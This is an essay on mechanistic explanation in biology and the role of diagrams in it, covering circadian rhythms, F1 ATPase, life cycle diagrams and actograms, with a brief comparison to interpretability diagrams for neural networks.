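# Diagrams in mechanistic explanation: what philosophers learned from biology, and what it asks of neural network diagrams

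## Mechanisms, phenomena and the kinds of diagram biologists draw

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they are arranged to produce a result together. Explanations in much of biology usually take this form, and biologists often develop them by drawing diagrams and redrawing them as results come in. Since about 2000, philosophers of biology have studied this kind of explanation closely, and some have also studied the diagrams, mainly those used in research on circadian rhythms, the roughly 24-hour cycles of living things. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now draw diagrams for a similar purpose, to show how a trained network gets from its input to its output. They have to settle much the same questions, such as what an arrow stands for and how to tell whether a diagram is right.

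### From laws to mechanisms

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science had a different picture of explanation, taken mainly from physics. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel defended the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "concerning laws"), on which a scientist fully explains an event by deriving it from a law of nature and the particular circumstances. For example, Galileo's law of free fall is d = ½gt², where d is the distance fallen, g the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared) and t the time. A scientist can use this law to explain why a stone fell 19.6 metres, given that it fell for two seconds, because ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6.

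Biology fits badly with the view that explaining something means deriving it from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), discuss cellular respiration, the process by which cells harvest energy from food and store it in molecules of ATP. In its last phase, the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced is one to three. Even if we call this a law, a biologist could use it to derive the ratio in a particular cell without knowing why it holds. It holds because the main ATP-making step occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched journal article titles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis". This search supports their argument less than the ATP case does, because a word in a title is weak evidence about the reasoning inside the paper,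 and they admit that some of the 302 concern side issues.

In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver also found few laws in molecular biology and neurobiology. Ohm's law helps describe some of what happens when nerve cells signal to each other, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Bechtel and Abrahamsen nevertheless keep laws as statements of especially robust and general phenomena, and hold that the mechanism behind a law explains why it is true.

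In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that explanations trace causes, which moved attention away from derivation, but he said little about the organized parts that biologists care about. The philosophers who turned to those parts are now called the New Mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), almost all of them came out of programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh, and they worked from detailed cases of how biologists made and tested discoveries. None of the New Mechanists cited above holds that every scientific explanation describes a mechanism.

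### Two definitions

The usual starting point is the definition of mechanisms by Machamer and his co-authors. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, counts their paper among the most cited in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. When DNA is copied, for example, the double helix unwinds and exposes its bases (the chemical units that make up the code), matching bases bond to them, and after several more stages there are two helices. The helix and the bases are the entities, and unwinding and bonding are activities. Machamer and colleagues insist on having both. They point out that penicillin cures pneumonia through something it does, not merely by being a substance.

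Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" because of its component parts, their operations and the organization of both. Its "orchestrated functioning" is responsible for one or more phenomena. They chose "operation" over "activity" to draw attention to the parts, since an operation usually has one part that acts and another that undergoes the change. For example, an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, acts on the substance that the reaction transforms.

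They also objected that the older definition, by referring to a start and a finish, encourages people to think of mechanisms as production lines, whereas a mechanism inside a living body responds continually to the larger system around it. The objection is fair up to a point, although Machamer and colleagues do allow for mechanisms with forks and cycles. It matters for a biological clock, which repeats its cycle every day and has no finishing condition. Anyone who describes the clock in terms of start and finish has to choose an arbitrary point in the cycle as the beginning.

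Later writers found both definitions too strict. "Regular" excludes mechanisms that work only once or occasionally, and "function" excludes mechanisms that serve no purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a "minimal" definition that many now accept: a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The choice of definition makes little difference for circadian clocks, which satisfy all three. "Part" and "operation" can also replace "entity" and "activity".

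### Taking a cistern apart

A toilet cistern is a mechanism most people have looked inside. Pressing the lever empties the tank. It refills to its previous level in a minute or so, and then the water stops running.

That refilling is the phenomenon to be explained. Abrahamsen and Bechtel (2014), in *Diagrams as Tools for Scientific Reasoning*, take the term from the philosophers Bogen and Woodward, who in 1988 distinguished phenomena from data. A phenomenon is a repeatable regularity, and data are the particular observations that give evidence of it. If somebody measured the water on five mornings and got 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.0 and 20.2 centimetres, those numbers would be data for the phenomenon that the tank refills to about 20 centimetres and stops. The mechanism doesn't have to explain the extra two millimetres on the fifth morning, which may have come from the ruler. Bogen and Woodward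 held that phenomena are part of the world. Abrahamsen and Bechtel add that researchers have to work to find them, often by plotting data until a pattern shows.

The cistern's parts include the lever, a flap over the outlet, a float, an arm and an inlet valve. Each part has an operation. For example, the lever lifts the flap, the float rides on the water and the arm pushes the valve shut. Organization is how the parts and operations are arranged in space and time. The float has to sit in the tank, the arm has to reach the valve, and the flap has to close before the tank can fill. Refilling depends on this organization, but weight is a simple sum over the parts, so it is the same whether or not they are assembled.

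The phenomenon also determines which components count as parts of the mechanism. The lid of the cistern plays no role in refilling, though it would belong to a mechanism for keeping dust out. Parts are much harder to identify in organisms. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out in *Diagrams as Vehicles for Scientific Reasoning* that the parts of one biological mechanism may be scattered through the body and may serve other mechanisms too. The scientist has to pick out, from many interacting components, the ones that work together to produce the phenomenon.

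Philosophers call taking a mechanism apart, physically or in thought, decomposition. One can start with the operations, which in a cistern are releasing the water, refilling and stopping the refill. Or one can start with the structure and separate the physical parts. These need to be parts that perform operations, since sawing the cistern into equal cubes would teach us nothing about how it works. In biology, different fields often take these two approaches separately. For example, microscopists had seen the folds inside mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's ATP, several years before anyone knew what the folds did.

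When a researcher links a part to an operation, each finding supports the other. Biologists had questioned whether the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, was real since its discovery in the nineteenth century. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it did not exist in living cells, and showed that they could create similar shapes from materials much like those used to stain cell samples. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for release. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, no serious investigator, including Palade, doubted the structure after that.

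In recomposition, the investigator puts the parts and operations back together, at least on paper, and shows that together they produce the phenomenon. Even a complete list of parts does not show this. In the cistern, the lever lifts the flap, the water runs out and the float sinks, which opens the valve. The flap then drops, the water rises, and the float rises with it until the arm closes the valve.

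The components of a mechanism can often be decomposed further. The inlet valve is itself a small mechanism with a washer and a spring, and the washer's rubber has a molecular structure. Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in every field stop at components they treat as unproblematic for their purposes. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and leave out the quantum physics of chemical bonds. The stopping point can move as a field changes.

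### Circadian rhythms and the genes behind them

Circadian rhythms (from the Latin for "about" and "day") occur in cyanobacteria, fungi, plants and animals, and in people they affect sleep, body temperature, alertness and metabolism. The organism generates them internally. In 1729 the French scientist de Mairan put mimosa plants, which fold their leaves every night, in a dark cupboard, and the leaves kept opening and folding daily. But light resets the rhythm, which biologists call entrainment. In constant darkness, a mouse has a cycle of a little under 24 hours, so it becomes active slightly earlier each day; a normal alternation of light and dark keeps the cycle at 24 hours. Entrainment also lets travellers adjust slowly to a new time zone.

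A molecular clock inside individual cells drives these rhythms. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), a step called transcription. In animal cells, this happens in the nucleus. The mRNA then moves into the surrounding cytoplasm, where the cell reads it and assembles the protein, a step called translation. A cell "expresses" a gene when it carries out these steps, and it can express the same gene strongly at one hour and weakly at another. Other proteins partly control expression by attaching to the promoter, a region of DNA near the start of the gene, and switching transcription on or holding it back. Proteins and mRNA break down over time, so their quantities fall unless the cell makes more. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and a mutant strain is a line of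 organisms that carries one.

The most important gene in the explanation of circadian rhythms is *period*, or *per*, first identified in fruit flies. Its protein, PER, helps to inhibit the transcription of *per*, so the more PER there is, the less of it the cell makes. This is negative feedback, in which the product of a process slows that process down.

The cistern also works by negative feedback, since the rising water shuts off its own supply, but it settles at one level, while a clock has to keep oscillating. Abrahamsen and Bechtel note that a negative feedback loop can produce oscillations, and can sustain them given enough delay and the right non-linearities (responses out of proportion to their causes). In a cistern with a slow leak and a float that reacts an hour late, the water would rise past the mark before the valve shut, then fall below it before the valve reopened. This cycle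 would repeat for as long as the water supply lasted. In the cell, the breakdown of molecules corresponds to the leak, and the delay comes from steps such as moving mRNA out of the nucleus and protein back in.

### Three kinds of diagram

In *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, Bechtel uses "diagram" broadly to mean a layout of marks in two or more dimensions. The marks stand for things, activities or information about them, and the spatial relations between marks convey relations between what they stand for. This includes graphs as well as pictures of molecules joined by arrows. Abrahamsen and Bechtel consider only figures that help explain, which usually excludes photographs and drawings of apparatus, and they divide the explanatory figures into three kinds.

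A phenomenon diagram shows the pattern to be explained. It is often a graph of two or more variables, such as a person's temperature plotted over two days. An explanatory relations diagram is almost always a graph too, and the two can look exactly alike. But at least one variable in an explanatory relations diagram is not part of the description of the phenomenon and may help to explain it, because it belongs to or affects a part or operation of the mechanism. A graph of *per* mRNA over a day is an example. The third kind, the mechanism diagram, shows the organized parts and operations themselves, typically with labels or icons for the parts and arrows for the operations.

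Biology journals contain rather few mechanism diagrams. In the manuscript on diagrams as vehicles, Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that a research paper on circadian rhythms typically has one or none, and that it tends to be the first figure or the last. A first figure shows the accepted view of the mechanism, so that readers can see where the new experiments fit, and a last figure shows the view the researchers have reached. Nearly all the figures in between present evidence for particular relations between variables. Even in review articles, diagrams of explanatory relations tend to outnumber diagrams of mechanisms. Bechtel and Abrahamsen offer no count, so these observations are the impressions of two close readers of the field.

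Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that mechanism diagrams are more than decoration added at the end to help the reader, because published figures are a poor sample of what scientists draw. Laboratories are full of mechanism diagrams, in notebooks and on whiteboards with warnings not to erase them, and very few are ever published. Published diagrams can also shape research. The biochemist Christian de Duve recalled that when an experiment on a liver enzyme failed unexpectedly, he thought at once of diagrams he had seen in two recent papers by Claude. From them he got the idea that the enzyme was attached to some structure inside the cell, which led him to the lysosome, the compartment in which cells break down waste. One scientist's memory proves little about scientists in general, but this is a clear example of diagrams contributing to a discovery.

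### Neural networks

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through layers of many simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which may run to many billions, until the outputs are good. No designer decides what each unit is for, so researchers have to look for the working parts afterwards, much as biologists do. They look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations (that a sentence is in French, say), and for circuits, which are the portions of a network that they propose as the source of a given behaviour. They test a proposal by intervening, for instance by setting an activation to zero,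 and seeing what changes downstream. Machamer and colleagues describe the same procedure in biology, where an experimenter alters one part of a running mechanism and watches the outcome. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account also includes mechanisms that process information, in which operations move or alter representations rather than chemicals. They were writing about the life sciences, however, so treating a network's features as parts, and the computations that link them as operations, extends their account. Machamer and colleagues suspected that their own account might also apply to cognitive mechanisms, but left the question open.

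## Fixing what the marks and the layout mean

To test a mechanism diagram, readers need to know what its shapes and arrows stand for and whether their positions on the page matter. In *Explanation in two dimensions* (2005), the philosopher Laura Perini gave an account of how diagrams convey this content, using an enzyme that makes ATP as her main example. She also asked why biologists draw diagrams at all, since on her account words could express the same content.

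### From marks to sentences

A written sentence consists of separate characters that a reader can identify, and its meaning depends on which characters it has and their order. Perini points out that diagrams also have separable characters, such as an oval, an arrow or the letters "ADP". In an electron micrograph, an image made with a beam of electrons, the shades of grey run into one another, so there are no separate characters to list.

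Diagrams differ from text in that positions on the page also carry meaning, so moving two marks may change what a diagram represents. Perini (2013), in *Diagrams in biology*, gives the example of a chemical notation in which a filled circle stands for a hydrogen atom, an open circle for an oxygen atom and a line for a bond. Two filled circles, each joined by a line to the same open circle, represent a water molecule, and the angle between the lines represents how the atoms lie relative to each other.

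A diagram of this sort can therefore be translated into sentences. The translator needs a word for each thing the characters stand for and each relation their positions stand for. A diagram has a finite number of characters, so the translator can coin any words the language lacks. The water diagram becomes "An oxygen atom has bonds to two hydrogen atoms, at an angle of about 104 degrees." But if the sentence has the same content, it is puzzling that biologists draw so many diagrams.

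### An enzyme with three states

F1 ATPase is a complex of proteins, found in mitochondria, that makes ATP out of two smaller molecules, ADP and phosphate. Producing ATP takes energy, and biochemists wanted to know how the energy enters the process. In the 1970s Paul Boyer's group at UCLA proposed the binding-change model. On this model, three chemically identical subunits do the work, and at any moment each is in a different one of three states:

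- A loose subunit binds ADP and phosphate.
- A tight subunit binds its contents so strongly that ADP and phosphate react to form ATP without any input of energy, but the ATP cannot leave.
- An open subunit binds so weakly that the ATP does leave.

All three subunits change state together or not at all. When energy is available, the tight subunit opens and releases its ATP. The loose subunit becomes tight, so its ADP and phosphate react, and the open subunit becomes loose and can bind a new pair. After three such steps, every subunit is back in its original state and the complex has released three molecules of ATP. Without energy, the subunits don't change state and ATP production stops, even if there is plenty of ADP and phosphate.

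The diagram of this model that Perini analyses needs only a few kinds of mark.

| Mark or position | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A wedge in one of three shapes | A subunit in the loose, tight or open state |
| Three wedges touching | These subunits belong to one complex |
| The name of a chemical in the hollow of a wedge | That subunit is holding that chemical |
| A horizontal arrow between two groups of wedges | The complex passes from one combination of states to the next |
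| The name of a chemical at the end of a curved arrow | The complex takes in or releases that chemical at this step |

The wedges are only labels for the subunits, which have quite different shapes, but a reader who didn't know these conventions could easily mistake them for pictures. The top wedge stands for the same subunit throughout, in a new state at each stage, though to such a reader the complex may seem to rotate.

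The same notation can also express a rival hypothesis. A diagram with three loose wedges touching, then an arrow to three tight wedges, then an arrow to three open wedges would mean that all the subunits change state together, so the enzyme releases ATP three molecules at a time. Because the notation allows either hypothesis, Boyer's diagram expresses a definite claim that experiments could show to be false.

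### Why biologists draw

One of Perini's two reasons for drawing is that some content is incomprehensible in any other form. In 1994 John Walker's group published a detailed structure of F1 ATPase, worked out by passing X-rays through crystals of it. A computer stores a structure like this as a long list of coordinates, which it can print or plot as a drawing. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and two that are far apart along the chain may end up side by side. A reader can see which ones do from the drawing. To find them from the list, the reader would have to calculate the relative positions of all the amino acids, and there are far too many.

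The binding-change model is easy enough to follow in words, so comprehensibility can't be the whole reason for using a diagram. Perini's other reason is that diagrams suit explanations that relate parts to a whole. Such an explanation has to identify the subunits and show how they depend on one another. In the diagram, each wedge identifies a subunit, and its place in the group shows how it relates to the rest of the complex. A written account has to name the parts and then state their relations one after another, and the form of the paragraph doesn't resemble the structure of the complex.

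This second reason is less convincing as a separate reason. Perini holds that the fit between diagram and explanation does more than make the explanation easier to understand, but it isn't clear what else a biologist gains from it. Someone who understood the model equally well from the text would have the same explanation.

Perini also argues that a diagram has an advantage over words only if positions or other visible features can show the relations that explain the phenomenon. A simple causal claim, such as that HIV infection causes AIDS, is just as clear in words, and drawing two names joined by an arrow would add nothing. The same is true of the claim that F1 ATPase is the complex that makes ATP.

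### Why a diagram can be easier to search

A diagram can be easier to use than a text with the same content. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent, but only the graph makes it obvious that the points lie on a smooth curve.

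Their first example is a problem about finding the ratio of two weights that balance in a system of three pulleys and several ropes. If the first weight is 1, the tensions in successive ropes are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The second weight hangs from a rope with tension 1 and a rope with tension 4, so it must be 5. Larkin and Simon solved the problem from a list of statements and from a diagram, using the same rules of physics. Both solutions took seven inferences, but a solver reading the list line by line would have to examine 138 items to find the statements the rules required. In the diagram, the information needed for each step was at one location or next to it, so the solver would have to do almost no searching.

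The 138 comes from a search procedure that Larkin and Simon stipulated, so it isn't a measurement of how people behave. Their second example also depends on an assumption. It asks for a geometry proof that two triangles are congruent, but the problem statement describes only the lines that form them. A computer program working from the statement had to add 78 elements, such as points, segments and angles, before it could use the theorems. A person who draws the figure sees most of these at once, and Larkin and Simon assume that this takes essentially no effort.

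An experiment by the psychologist Jiajie Zhang, which Bechtel describes, offers some evidence from people. In Zhang's game, players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because every winning set forms a straight line when the numbers are written in a grid with 4, 9, 2 in the top row, 3, 5, 7 in the middle and 8, 1, 6 at the bottom. Participants played against a computer that always went first and never lost, so their best possible result was a draw. They took much longer to work out how to get one in the number version than on the ordinary board.

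Larkin and Simon stress that a diagram helps only if it groups the information that people will use together and the reader knows what to do with it. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not know how to make inferences from them.

### An objection about very large molecules

Anta (2019), in *Indispensability and Effectiveness of Diagrams in Molecular Biology*, rejects Perini's claim that sentences can carry the same content as diagrams. He argues that they cannot do this for large molecules such as the protein haemoglobin, because a full description would have to express every position, distance and angle, and no computer could process it.

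Anta's own paper contains the means to test this. Next to a picture of haemoglobin he prints part of the text file from which a computer draws it. One line puts a nitrogen atom at (23.856, 7.434, 6.252) and the next puts a carbon atom at (23.660, 7.280, 7.655). The units are ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. The file doesn't give the distance between the two atoms, but anyone can work it out with Pythagoras' theorem:

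√(0.196² + 0.154² + 1.403²) ≈ 1.42 ångströms

This is about the usual length of a carbon-nitrogen bond. A protein of 4,000 atoms has about eight million pairs of atoms, and a laptop can calculate all the distances in seconds.

Anta says the file is useful only for producing the picture. But the computer gets the positions in the picture from the file, so every position in the picture is also in the file. He also concedes even a sophisticated diagram cannot show every spatial relation in a molecule. If a representation had to state them all, diagrams would fail too.

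He also points to the difficulty of predicting how a protein folds from its amino acid sequence. In 2019 no program could do this reliably, but since 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 has done it for a great many proteins. In any case, the sequence is a different text from the list of coordinates and contains much less information about structure. The only part of his objection that holds is that people can't grasp a large molecule from a list of numbers, which Perini had already said.

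### Three kinds of diagram in biology

Perini's own later work provides a better reason to qualify the claim about translation. In 2013 Perini divided biological diagrams into three kinds, according to how their form relates to their content. In all three, relatively few visible features carry meaning. In a line graph, for example, the position of the line matters but its thickness doesn't.

In pictorial diagrams, the exact shapes on the page represent exact shapes in the world. Perini's example comes from a 1986 study of the ATP-making complex, in which researchers averaged many blurry microscope images and drew contour lines over the result. The lines mark the edge of the complex, where the signal falls off steeply. Readers can't reliably see that edge in the grey shading underneath.

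Compositional diagrams, such as the binding-change diagram, consist of separate characters that may be no more than labels. Schematic drawings use general features, such as one thing being inside another, to represent equally general facts. In a textbook drawing of a cell, for instance, a broken line around a dark patch means that the nucleus has a membrane with pores and contains a dense structure called the nucleolus. It doesn't mean that every nucleus has that outline, or that the nucleolus is always in that spot.

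The argument that diagrams can be translated depends on their having separable characters, so it applies cleanly only to compositional diagrams. A contour line, for example, has no separable characters. The argument still covers most mechanism diagrams, because they are at least largely compositional.

It can be an advantage that labels leave so much out. When Boyer's group proposed the binding-change model, nobody knew the detailed structure of the complex, so a diagram showing the subunits' shapes would have gone beyond the evidence. The wedges did not represent those shapes. The model did imply that the complex is asymmetric, because a protein's shape determines what it does, and three subunits that are always in different states must therefore have different shapes. Walker's group found this asymmetry in their structure, although their picture looks nothing like the diagram with the wedges.

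### What space on the page can mean

The layout of a diagram can mean several things. Sheredos and Bechtel note in *Imagining Mechanisms with Diagrams* that space on the page sometimes represents physical space, as on a map. On a graph it represents quantities. In many mechanism diagrams it represents nothing and only keeps the marks far enough apart for arrows to connect them. The touching wedges show only that the subunits belong together.

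One figure may use space in more than one way. Bechtel discusses a 2008 diagram of the mammalian circadian clock that shows genes, proteins and the connections between them. The border between nucleus and cytoplasm represents a real boundary in the cell, and a line that crosses it represents a molecule moving from one to the other. The rest of the layout does not represent location, so two proteins drawn at opposite ends of the cytoplasm need not be far apart in the cell. Some arrows stand for the expression of a gene and others for the transport of a protein, while a line with a squared end stands for inhibition.

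Even where position matters, not every difference in position counts. In one common way of drawing glucose, chemists tell two forms of the sugar apart by whether a particular OH group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) is below the ring or to the side. Anta points out that drawing the group a millimetre lower would not change what the drawing means.

Readers who don't know a diagram's conventions tend to see its layout as physical space even when it represents something else. Bechtel reports a 2002 experiment by Kozhevnikov, Hegarty and Mayer, who showed people a graph of an object's position over time. The line was flat, then sloped down, then was flat again, which meant that the object was still, then moved at a constant speed, then stopped. People who scored low on tests of spatial ability described something like a car driving along a level road, down a hill and onto level road again. None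 of them read the graph correctly, while all of the high scorers did. In a later study with similar graphs, artists tended to see a path through a landscape, but scientists did not.

Lines can mislead in a similar way. Zacks and Tversky found that when a line on a graph joins two separate categories, people often assume there are values in between. One participant wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is."

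These experiments used graphs, and Bechtel notes that cognitive scientists had not specifically studied the mechanism diagrams that biologists use. We can reasonably infer that newcomers misread those too, because a figure such as the clock diagram gives them more chances to go wrong. It mixes spatial and non-spatial layout, and the reader has to know which is which.

### The immortal mosquito

The life cycle diagram is a convention that most people learn at school. A typical one shows a mosquito's eggs, larva, pupa and adult in a circle, with an arrow from each stage to the next and a last one from the adult back to the eggs. Sidzinska, Wallis and Hoffman (2025), in *Life Spirals*, argue that such diagrams represent something false. The arrow from larva to pupa means that the larva turns into the pupa. If the last arrow means the same, the adult turns into its own eggs and the mosquito never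 dies.

Sidzinska and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which David Menendez and colleagues looked at several hundred life cycle diagrams in books and online. Of these, 81 per cent were circular, and 99 per cent of the circular ones were closed loops.

Biologists disagree about what these diagrams are for, and Sidzinska and colleagues argue that a closed loop fails on every account. It leaves out the end if it is meant to show the stages of a life, and the new individual if it is meant to show reproduction. Some biologists take the diagrams to show how a species persists, but a species persists because new organisms, slightly different from their parents, replace the old ones. A loop that returns to the same eggs cannot show that variation, on which evolution depends.

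As an alternative, they propose a spiral. Their example uses frogs and labels each stage with a number for the generation and a letter for the stage, so an adult of the first generation (1d) gives rise to a fertilized egg of the second (2a). Solid arrows stand for development, dashed arrows stand for reproduction, and a skull and crossbones marks each death.

Sidzinska and colleagues argue that the last arrow, from frog to egg, would be wrong even if death could be harmlessly left out because children already know that animals die. A tadpole passes through intermediate forms as it becomes a frog, but there are no such forms between a frog and an egg.

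This is a good answer if both arrows mean the same thing, but the mosquito diagram has no legend, and Sidzinska and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the meaning themselves. The pictures could instead represent types of stage, with the last arrow meaning "produces". The diagram would then be true, since adult mosquitoes produce eggs. Sidzinska and colleagues consider a similar defence, that the loop shows the stages every member of the species goes through, and reply that a spiral shows this better because it includes more than one generation. That may make the spiral preferable, but it doesn't make the loop false. The more secure criticism is that the diagram uses one kind of arrow for both growth and reproduction, so readers must already know the biology to tell which one an arrow means.

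Some evidence suggests that the format affects what students learn. In a 2024 study by Jennifer Landin and Abigail Cozart, students who saw a linear life cycle diagram were better at answering questions about survival, variation among offspring and variation between generations than students who saw a circular one. The experiment supports the case against circles, but not the case for spirals, which Sidzinska and colleagues say still need testing.

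Some mechanisms should be drawn as a closed loop. In the circadian clock, for example, the protein PER acts back on its own gene, so an arrow that returns to the gene is correct. In the mosquito diagram, a dashed arrow from adult to eggs, explained in a legend, would remove most of the confusion.

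## Plotting the phenomenon and what depends on what

Biologists had to describe the daily rhythm precisely and find something inside the organism that varied with it before anyone could draw an arrow from the PER protein back to its gene. They did much of this with graphs, but older kinds were not always good enough.

In 1868 Wunderlich published body temperatures from more than 25,000 people, taken several times a day. His readings showed that people are coolest early in the morning and more than 1 °C warmer by the afternoon. He printed only summary tables, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that it takes effort to find the oscillation in them. A line graph of one person's temperature over two days makes the oscillation obvious, but it doesn't make it easy to see exactly how long each cycle lasts or whether it starts at the same time every day. Circadian researchers need to know both, so they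 use a format called the actogram.

### Reading an actogram

Each line of an actogram shows one day, read from left to right, with a mark wherever the animal was active. The next day goes directly underneath, with the hours aligned. In the invented record below, each character is one hour and # means activity. The lights are on for the first 12 hours of days 1 to 3. From day 4 the animal is in constant darkness, apart from a brief pulse of light on day 6.

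```
Day 1   ------------########----
Day 2   ------------########----
Day 3   ------------########----
Day 4   -----------########-----
Day 5   ----------########------
Day 6   ---------########-------   light pulse
Day 7   -----------########-----
Day 8   ----------########------
```

The slope of the block of activity gives the length of the animal's own cycle, which biologists call its free-running period. If activity starts at the same hour every day, the period is 24 hours. Here, in darkness, it starts an hour earlier each day, so the period is 23 hours. The pulse interrupts this drift and delays the next bout of activity.

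Real drifts are usually smaller. Bechtel and Abrahamsen reproduce an actogram of a mouse, published by Lowrey and Takahashi in 2004, that covers more than 50 days. The mouse had a normal cycle of light and dark for the first few days and constant darkness after that, with a light pulse on one of the later days. Four phenomena are visible in its record:

- While the lights go on and off, the mouse is active almost entirely in the dark.
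- In constant darkness it still has one main period of activity per cycle.
- Its activity then starts slightly earlier each day.
- The light pulse delays its activity the next day, after which the drift resumes from the new starting time.

The earliest actogram that Bechtel and Abrahamsen could find dates from 1926. Johnson was studying which mammals are active by day and which by night. He recorded a mouse's activity on a disc turned by a clock. The tracing was a smooth circle that jumped whenever the mouse moved. He then unrolled each day's circle into a straight line and stacked the lines. The mouse kept its usual rhythm in constant light and constant darkness, but reversed it fairly quickly when Johnson lit the cage at night instead of by day.

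Stacking made the days easy to compare, but a line has ends, unlike a circle. A bout of activity that runs past the right-hand edge has to continue at the left of the next line, where it looks like a separate bout. Later researchers dealt with this by double plotting. Each line covers 48 hours, and its second half appears again as the first half of the line below, so a bout that is cut at the edge of one line is whole in the middle of another. Nearly every day therefore appears twice, and a newcomer may count one bout as two. Modern actograms also have a bar along the top, and often shading, to show when it was dark, whereas Johnson's had only written labels down the side.

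### When light resets the clock

An actogram shows what one pulse of light did to one animal. To find out how the effect depends on the time of the pulse, researchers have to give pulses at many different times and plot the results together on a graph called a phase response curve.

Hastings and Sweeney made the first one in 1958, using a single-celled marine organism that glows when disturbed. They kept it in constant darkness and gave different groups three hours of light at different times. Their figure has a vertical line at each hour when groups left in darkness glowed most brightly, and a row for each group that received light, with a small triangle at the hour of its peak. To find the effect of the light, the reader has to judge how far each triangle is from the nearest vertical line, which is easy to get wrong. Bechtel and Abrahamsen put one of the vertical lines at hour 31, but use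 hour 30 when they work through an example. The group in that example peaked at hour 32, so the light delayed its peak by either one hour or two.

Two years later DeCoursey plotted the shift itself. She kept flying squirrels in constant darkness and gave them ten-minute pulses of light. The horizontal axis of her graph shows the time of the pulse, relative to when the squirrel usually began running in its wheel. The vertical axis shows how much later or earlier the squirrel began running afterwards. Light near the usual start of activity made the squirrels begin later, light 8 to 12 hours after that start made them begin earlier, and light during the rest of the cycle had no effect. This pattern makes sense for a nocturnal animal. If it is still light when the squirrel gets up, it has got up too early, and if it is already light near the end of its activity, it should have finished sooner.

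DeCoursey's format became standard, though she put delays above zero and advances below, and later researchers reversed the axis. Her curve is much easier to read than Hastings and Sweeney's figure, but it reduces an animal's response to a single number for each pulse. A researcher still needs the actogram to see whether the shift lasted, or how steady the rhythm was beforehand.

Graphs like these can help explain a phenomenon as well as provide evidence about its mechanism. The phase response curve, for example, helps explain how an animal keeps to a 24-hour day. Take a mouse with a free-running period of 23 hours and 42 minutes, and suppose that it responds to light as the squirrels do. Without light to reset its clock, it would become active 18 minutes earlier each day. It would soon be getting up before dark, when light delays its clock. The mouse therefore settles at a starting time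 where the evening light delays it by 18 minutes a day, which cancels the drift. Although the curve does not show what is being shifted inside the mouse, it does show how large a shift light produces at each point in the cycle. Even a complete diagram of the clock's parts would not explain the mouse's starting time unless it included that information.

### Flies with 19-hour and 28-hour days

The first good candidate for a part of the clock came from fruit flies. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and his supervisor at Caltech, Seymour Benzer, reported three mutant strains with abnormal rhythms. The paper is also a chapter of Konopka's doctoral thesis, *Circadian Clock Mutants of Drosophila Melanogaster* (1972).

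Konopka and Benzer treated male flies with a chemical that causes mutations, and arranged the matings so that every son inherited a treated X chromosome. A male has only one X, so he has no second copy to mask a mutation on it. At least twice as many normal flies emerge from their pupal cases in daylight as in the dark. Konopka and Benzer bred a stock from each son and looked for any in which males emerged about equally by day and by night. They obtained three mutants from about 2,000 sons.

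To measure the rhythms, they moved several hundred pupae of each strain into constant darkness and counted the flies that emerged each hour. The darkness was important because a bright enough cycle of light and dark forces the short-period and long-period mutants into a 24-hour rhythm, as Konopka later found. Their line graphs show peaks about 24 hours apart for normal flies, 19 for one mutant and 28 for another, and no clear peaks for the third mutant.

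Those graphs show only the rhythm of a population, because each fly emerges just once. The graph for the arrhythmic flies would look the same whether they lacked working clocks or had working clocks that were out of step with each other. So Konopka and Benzer also put single flies in small chambers and tracked their movements with infrared light, which does not affect the fly's clock. They worked out the period from when activity stopped each day, since it usually stopped more abruptly than it started.

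| Strain | Period in a population (emergence) | Average period in single females (activity) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 24 hours | 24.5 hours (8 flies) |
| Short-period | about 19 hours | 19.5 hours (5 flies) |
| Long-period | about 28 hours | 28.6 hours (4 flies) |
| Arrhythmic | none | none (4 flies) |

The arrhythmic flies had no rhythm individually either. The agreement between the two columns also suggests that the mutations affect a clock that times both kinds of behaviour, not just the machinery for emerging.

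Konopka and Benzer plotted these recordings as actograms, but they started a new row every 19 hours for the short-period fly and every 28 hours for the long-period fly, instead of every 24. Each mutant's activity therefore stays in roughly the same place from row to row, which shows that its rhythm is regular. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that this layout also hides how abnormal the rhythm is. On 24-hour rows, the short-period fly's activity would begin four or five hours earlier every day.

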